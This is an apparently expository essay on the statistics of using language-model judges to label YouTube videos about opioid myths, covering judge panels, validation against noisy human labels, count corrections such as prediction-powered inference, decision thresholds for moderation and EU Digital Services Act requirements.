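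In one example, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike and judge 2 behaves differently. Yes and no are equally likely before the judges vote. Judge 1 votes no, and judges 2 and 3 vote yes.

| | Probability of these votes if the answer is no | Probability if the answer is yes | Resulting chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the judges as independent | 0.0023 | 0.0702 | 97% |
| Using the real dependence | 0.0048 | 0.0002 | 4% |

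Both rows use correct figures for how often each judge votes yes, so the false assumption of independence alone turns a confident no into a confident yes. The example is artificial because judges 1 and 3 vote yes more than 90% of the time when the answer is no, and nobody would knowingly put such judges on a panel.

The results on real data are less extreme but still substantial. Balasubramanian and colleagues had six models judge whether passages answered a question, whether online comments were toxic and whether news summaries were correct.

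| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Dependence the same for both answers | Dependence allowed to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Toxicity is the closest of the three to content moderation. The researchers deliberately included many disputed comments. In half of the sample, between a quarter and three quarters of the human annotators had called the comment toxic. People disagreed about these comments, as they do about conflict cases.

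The last column has the best results because the pattern of agreement can itself be evidence. If models nearly always agree about harmless comments but split over toxic ones, a split vote is a sign of toxicity, but a majority vote ignores it. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges may not eliminate a vote count's errors, even if each judge is better than chance, because all the judges can make the same mistake. For example, if 30% of a set of videos support myths and a fifth of those contain sarcasm that every model misreads, the panel will get at least 6% of the videos wrong, regardless of its size.

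The method needs no human labels, but it would be hard to use in a study the size of MythTriage. The toxicity results used 3,000 comments to estimate how the models depend on one another, and MythTriage has only 256 conflict cases. Three judges are also too few for the fullest version of the method, which has 13 unknown quantities. Their yes and no votes can form only eight patterns, which give seven independent frequencies, so estimating all 13 quantities would require human labels.

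A simple panel may also do worse than its best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the middle verdict of several judges was never more accurate than the best single judge by a statistically clear margin. When the three language models judged all the criteria at once, their middle verdict was less accurate than the best judge on all nine sets of items, by up to 14.7 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because researchers need human labels to identify the best judge. If they have labels, it is probably better to test several models and use the best one than to take a vote. They can still use the other models to pick out videos for a person to watch.

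## Checking the judge against people and correcting the counts

In MythTriage, GPT-4.1's accuracy of 0.93 on conflict cases is its rate of agreement with human labels, and people make mistakes on these videos too. The two reviewers agreed on roughly five-sixths of their second batch. Suppose that each video has one right label out of two, and that the reviewers are equally accurate and err independently. If $h$ is the chance that a reviewer is right, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

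$$h^2 + (1-h)^2 = \tfrac{5}{6}, \quad \text{which gives } h \approx 0.91.$$

For the first batch, where the reviewers agreed on about two-thirds of the cases, $h$ is only 0.79. On these assumptions, a single reviewer mislabels about one conflict case in ten, even after long discussion. One reviewer working alone labelled half of the test set.

If the human labels are right 90% of the time, an agreement of 0.93 is compatible with a true accuracy from 0.83 to 0.97. The judge's accuracy is 0.97 if every disagreement falls on a video that the person got wrong, and 0.83 if the judge repeats all the person's mistakes and adds its own. A judge that never erred would agree with the person only 90% of the time, so any higher agreement means that the two sometimes made the same mistakes, which is plausible here because both had read GPT-4o's notes. The labels that two people settled by discussion are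 probably more than 90% accurate, so the real range may be narrower.

### Mistakes and defensible differences

Some conflict cases may not have one right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three sources of disagreement between people: lapses of attention, differences of interpretation, and the need to pick one option when several seem reasonable. A reviewer who missed the half-minute about detoxification in the 12-minute video made a mistake, and would probably change the label after seeing the passage. If two reviewers both noticed the passage but weigh its danger differently, neither has made a mistake that more careful viewing would fix, although a written rule about harm might help them agree.

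Researchers can find out which kind of disagreement they have by letting reviewers mark every label they consider reasonable. Suppose that 60 of 100 videos with conflicting claim labels have one defensible overall label, while "supports" and "opposes" are both defensible for the other 40. When reviewers must choose one label, they always pick "opposes" for those 40. Judge C labels the 60 clear videos correctly but picks "supports" for the other 40. Judge D picks "opposes" for the 40 but gets ten of the clear videos wrong. Ordinary accuracy is 60% for C and 90% for D, even though all of C's labels are defensible and ten of D's are not.

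Guerdan and colleagues found a similar reversal when five commercial models rated the toxicity of text. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings. They also treat filtering content and estimating prevalence as separate goals, since a judge can suit one and not the other. Judge C would be a poor choice for a count that follows the reviewers' convention, because it would raise the share of "supports" by 40 percentage points.

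A count therefore needs a stated convention. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines the correct label for a subjective task as the one a chosen review procedure would produce. By that definition, the accuracy of 0.93 estimates how often GPT-4.1 gives the label the MythTriage reviewers would settle on.

### Judges on questions that divide people

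A judge can also be decisive where people are split. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected ten sets of questions with two defensible answers, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. Where they had human answers, they mostly kept questions on which at most 70% of people chose the same side.

The researchers gave the questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked directly, with "debatable" as an option, the models often stayed neutral. The researchers then had each model write a short case for each side and a second copy judge them. The judges could declare a tie, but all five models took sides much more often than when they answered directly. The judges with the most consistent preferences matched the spread of human answers least well. Scoring each case separately gave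 more mixed results. On some kinds of question, it produced more ties than direct questioning had produced neutral answers.

A judge can prefer one essay to another without taking its side, because the essay may be better written. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position itself. A judge of overall stance might similarly favour whichever side a speaker argues more fluently. This evidence is indirect for documents whose claim labels conflict, because the study's five models are old and judging a debate differs from deciding what a video communicates.

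The finding about answer options is probably more useful. In an early test without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o tended to pick a side. The MythTriage judge has no "mixed" label and is instructed to use "neither" sparingly, so a firm verdict from it is weak evidence that people would agree on the video's stance.

### Reading a small test

Even with perfect human labels, 126 videos would leave a fair amount of uncertainty. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a share $\hat{a}$ measured on $n$ videos:

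$$\frac{\hat{a} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 117 matches out of 126, the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.96. The table adds three invented results. Two of them come from the earlier breakdowns that reproduce GPT-4.1's published scores.

| Result | Matches | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test videos (published) | 117 of 126 | 0.93 | 0.87–0.96 |
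| Recommended videos only (invented) | 58 of 63 | 0.92 | 0.83–0.97 |
| "Supports" videos found, breakdown A (invented) | 37 of 40 | 0.93 | 0.80–0.97 |
| "Supports" videos found, breakdown B (invented) | 7 of 13 | 0.54 | 0.29–0.77 |

In breakdown B, the judge might find anywhere from less than a third to more than three-quarters of the myth-promoting videos. Reporting only overall accuracy hides both the weak result and how little evidence there is about it. These intervals also assume that the videos are independent. If several come from one channel, a single misreading of the speaker can cause several errors, so the true interval is wider.

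The test has to contain only conflict cases because the fixed rule handles everything else. Only about 3.5% of the search videos in MythTriage are conflict cases, so a random sample of 200 would contain about seven. Even if the judge got all seven wrong, 96.5% of the final labels would be unaffected. In the recommendation data, a random sample of 1,000 videos would contain about one conflict case.

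Researchers also need separate videos for choosing a prompt, choosing a model and measuring the final accuracy, because choosing a prompt or model on the test videos can inflate its score. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that a related problem arises in statistical correction when researchers use the same data to train a model and correct its errors. The errors then look too small, and the confidence intervals are too narrow.

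A judge's error rate should be reported separately for each direction of error. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check constructed science answers against lists of ten points. Only 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, but almost all the errors were acceptances of missing points. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 points caused 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few points could reduce errors substantially.

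Zhu also shows why statistics that need no human labels can't replace this comparison. A common measure of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones. It barely distinguished the judge from a perfect one because it depended mainly on how varied the answers were.

### How errors distort a count

When people use a judge to estimate how common something is, its errors in the two directions can cancel out, but usually only in part. Let $p$ be the true share of documents that support the myths and $q$ the share that the judge labels "supports". *Sensitivity* is the share of truly supporting documents that the judge labels "supports". *Specificity* is the share of the other documents that it correctly gives some other label. The judge's "supports" labels are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

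$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge labels 60% of 1,000 videos "supports", with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected share is then $p = 0.40/0.75 \approx 0.53$. Of the 600 videos labelled "supports", about 507 really support the myths and about 93 are false alarms. The judge also missed about 27 videos that support them.

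The size and direction of the distortion depend on the true share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw count is right only when

$$p = \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity}},$$

which is 0.80 for this judge. Below that it counts too many supporting videos, and above it too few. If only 5% of the videos supported the myths, the judge would report about 24%. The same judge can therefore be adequate for a collection full of myths and useless for one where they are rare.

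The correction adds uncertainty because researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. With $n$ videos that only the judge has labelled, $m_1$ human-labelled videos that support the myths and $m_0$ that don't, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}.$$

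In the example, 100 human labels from a random sample would give a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.63. That interval includes the uncorrected 0.60, so the raw count could still be right.

Reporting the judge's raw share with an ordinary margin of error would be worse than correcting it. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, with 200 human labels and 1,000 judge labels, the corrected interval contained the true share about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few values of the true share.

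Overall stance has three labels, so the full correction uses a table of how often the judge gives each label to documents of each true type. Researchers invert that table to recover the true share of documents with each label. The correction needs enough human-labeled examples of every label, but both invented breakdowns of the MythTriage test have only four or five "neither" videos. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or restricting the table's structure when examples are this scarce.

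### When the correction makes things worse

The formula works only if the judge has the same error rates on the human-labelled documents as on the rest. Suppose researchers measure the judge's specificity as 0.80 on search videos, but it is really 0.70 on recommended videos, of which 53% support the myths. The judge would then label about 65% of the recommended videos "supports", and the correction would give 60% instead of 53%. Someone comparing the two sources could report a difference of about 7 points that doesn't exist.

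Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such mismatches cause larger errors as the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, shrinks. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models in a comparison can reverse the result, and Fiedler found a case where the corrected estimate ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

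A researcher who measures YouTube every year, or compares it with TikTok, is in a similar position. Fiedler recommends reporting the value for each group and the difference between groups. If the difference is clearly not zero, the groups need separate human labels. Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that they can share labels, especially when samples are small.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

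Researchers who can draw a random sample from the collection itself have a simpler option. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, starts with the judge's share for the whole collection and subtracts its average error on the sample:

$$\hat{p} = q_{\text{all}} - (q_{\text{sample}} - h_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample that people label "supports". If the judge labels 60% of all documents and 61% of the sample "supports", and people label 54% of the same sample "supports", the estimate is 0.60 − (0.61 − 0.54) = 0.53. The method doesn't depend on how the judge works. If the sample is random, a bad judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

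A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

$$\hat{p} = h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}}).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best value of $\lambda$ and the variance of each estimate. The table applies these formulas to the example above, with 100 random videos labelled by both people and the judge and 1,000 more labelled only by the judge.

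| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.098 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±0.092 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.073 |
| PPI++, with $\lambda$ = 0.71 | ±0.067 |

The sensitivity and specificity correction is hardly better than ignoring the judge. With PPI++, the 100 human labels are as useful as about 213 would be without a judge. The judge therefore helps, but its thousands of free labels still contribute less here than another 120 or so careful human labels would.

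Sometimes the judge doesn't help. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven models on human preferences between chatbot answers, and for all seven, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than their correction method did. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the method to be more precise than human labels alone, even when the true share is 50%, the most favourable case. The method did have an advantage on an easier benchmark.

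The right method depends on where the human labels come from. Prediction-powered inference is biased if the labelled sample has a different mix of stances from the target collection, as when researchers pick videos rich in myths. The sensitivity and specificity formula still works with a different mix, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. For a new sample, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels are needed, given the number of model labels.

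#### Sampling some videos more often than others

A random sample of all the videos would contain very few conflict cases. *Design-based supervised learning* lets researchers sample some kinds of document more heavily, as long as they know each document's chance of selection. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for studying how labels relate to other variables, such as whether popular posts contain more hate speech. In a simulation of that kind, 95% confidence intervals computed directly from labels with 90% accuracy contained the true value only 40% of the time, because the label errors were related to the other variables and didn't average out.

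Their method replaces each label with

$$\tilde{Y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(Y - g),$$

where $g$ is a prediction based on the model's label and other information, $\pi$ is the document's chance of selection, $R$ is 1 if a person labelled it and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is the human label (1 for "supports"). Suppose $g$ is 0.3 and $\pi$ is 0.1. If nobody checks the video, its value stays at 0.3. If a person checks it and says "supports", its value becomes 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3. For a video that truly supports the myths, the average over many possible samples is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, which is the correct label.

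For the recommendation data in MythTriage, researchers could label all 193 conflict cases and a random 0.2% of the other videos (about 330). The random sample would also catch claim-label errors in videos that are never sent to the judge. But each sampled video would stand for 500 others, so one human mistake could move the estimated share by 0.3 percentage points.

These methods need human labels that are right, or that at least follow the chosen convention. Guerdan and colleagues warn that prediction-powered inference inherits any problems in labels from people who had to pick one option. Chew and Williams extend the design-based method to studies where two people label a sample and an expert reviews only some of it. The expert can review most of the disagreements but must also see a random share of the agreements. In MythTriage, reviewing some agreements could reveal videos on which GPT-4o's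 notes had misled both reviewers in the same way. In Chew and Williams' experiments, when the extra human labels carried useful information, adding them to the expert's labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's alone.

If the set of conflict cases is small, people could label all of them. The search videos in MythTriage last 7.17 minutes on average. If the 130 videos that GPT-4.1 labelled alone are about as long, one person could watch them all in 16 hours.

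### How far the conflict cases could move the opioid study's results

The main findings in MythTriage barely depend on the judge. Jung and colleagues summarise search results with a bias score, which is the share that support myths minus the share that oppose them. The overall score is about 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so the search results oppose myths more often than they support them.

There are 63 conflict cases among the 1,776 different search videos. Changing one from "opposes" to "supports" adds one video to the first group and removes one from the second, which moves the score by 2/1,776. If each video counts once, changing all 63 in the same direction would move it by

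$$\frac{2 \times 63}{1{,}776} \approx 0.07.$$

The score would still be about −0.03. The published shares count search results, and a video can appear in several. The sign would reverse only if all 63 videos were mislabelled as "opposes" and together filled more than 5% of the 2,893 results. That would take at least 2.3 results per video, and the average for all videos is 1.6. A more realistic error rate of one in six would move the score by about 0.01, even if every error went the same way.

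The results for single topics are less secure. Heroin scores −0.02 and methadone −0.04, so their signs would change if slightly more than 1% of heroin results and 2% of methadone results moved from "opposes" to "supports". If the eight topics had equal numbers of results, that would be about four results for heroin and eight for methadone. Methadone videos have many labels on both sides, so conflict cases are probably common there. Calling both topics evenly split would be safer. Kratom scores +0.14, so about 7% of its results would have to move from "supports" to "opposes" to change its sign.

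People resolved all of these search conflicts, so the uncertainty comes from human judgement. In the recommendation data, reversing all 130 of the model's verdicts would move the overall score by less than 0.002. The effect on the first step of recommendations could be larger, because that step has only 3,107 different videos. If all 130 videos appeared there, they would make up 4.2% of its videos, compared with the 4.9% of its recommendations that support myths. Such a concentration is unlikely, but Jung and colleagues don't report how the conflict cases were spread across the five steps.

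These limits cover only errors in resolving conflicts. Wrong claim labels on the other 1,713 search videos could easily matter more.

### Acting on one video

Errors that cancel out in a count can still affect the people who made the videos. If a judge wrongly labels 50 videos "supports" and another 50 "opposes", the totals are exactly right, but a platform that acts on the labels makes 100 wrong decisions. The corrections above can't identify which labels are wrong. In the earlier example, they show only that about 93 of the 600 "supports" labels are false alarms. Egami and colleagues likewise designed their method for patterns across documents, and an adjusted label of 7.3 is meaningless for a single video.

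The problem is worse when violations are rare. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 84% of "supports" labels are correct when 53% of the videos support the myths, but only 20% are correct when 5% of the videos do. At that lower rate, if a platform removed every flagged video, 80% of the removals would be mistakes.

The costs of the two errors also differ. Leaving up a video that persuades someone to stop taking methadone could contribute to a death, while wrongly restricting one could hide good advice and harm its maker. Let $P$ be the probability that a video supports the myths, $C_m$ the cost of missing a supporting video and $C_f$ the cost of wrongly restricting another. Restricting the video has the lower expected cost when

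$$P > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is four times as harmful as a wrongful restriction, the threshold is 0.2. If a wrongful restriction is twice as harmful as a miss, the threshold is about 0.67. A mistaken link to medical information does little harm, so a platform might use a low threshold for adding one and a much higher threshold for removal.

Human review gives a third option. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 4 units, a wrongful restriction a loss of 1, and a review a loss of 0.3, and the reviewer is always right. Review then has the lowest expected loss whenever $P$ is between 0.075 and 0.70. In practice, reviewers also make mistakes on conflict cases, so the range should be narrower, or two people should review the cases where a mistake would cause the largest loss.

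These thresholds assume that $P$ is accurate. Researchers can check this by grouping human-labelled conflict cases by the judge's stated probability. About 70% of the videos given a probability near 0.7 should have the human label "supports". Since judges can be confident on questions that divide people, a platform shouldn't rely on low confidence alone to find uncertain cases. It could also send videos for human review when the judge and a fixed rule disagree, or when the judge's verdict changes between runs. To avoid anchoring, the reviewer should form an opinion before seeing the judge's verdict.

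### Keeping the claim labels and giving reasons

A platform that keeps only the overall stance discards most of what a reviewer needs. If it also keeps the claim labels, the passages behind them, and the model and prompt version, a reviewer can check the disputed step. If the labeller misread one sentence, the reviewer can correct that label and reconsider the overall stance. Researchers with a different view of harm can also apply their own rule to the same labels without rerunning the model.

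In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, also requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. With some exceptions, this covers demotion as well as removal. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and how the user can challenge the decision.

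Telling an uploader "Our system found that this video supports opioid myths overall" would probably be too vague. YouTube's medical policy prohibits particular claims, so the uploader needs to know which claim broke the rule and where it appears. A claim label shown with its passage can provide both. The judge's written justification is less dependable, because it may not reflect what determined the verdict.

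Article 20 also bars larger online platforms from deciding a user's complaint by automated means alone. The person handling the complaint needs the passages and enough of the surrounding video to recognise a quotation, a joke or a later correction.
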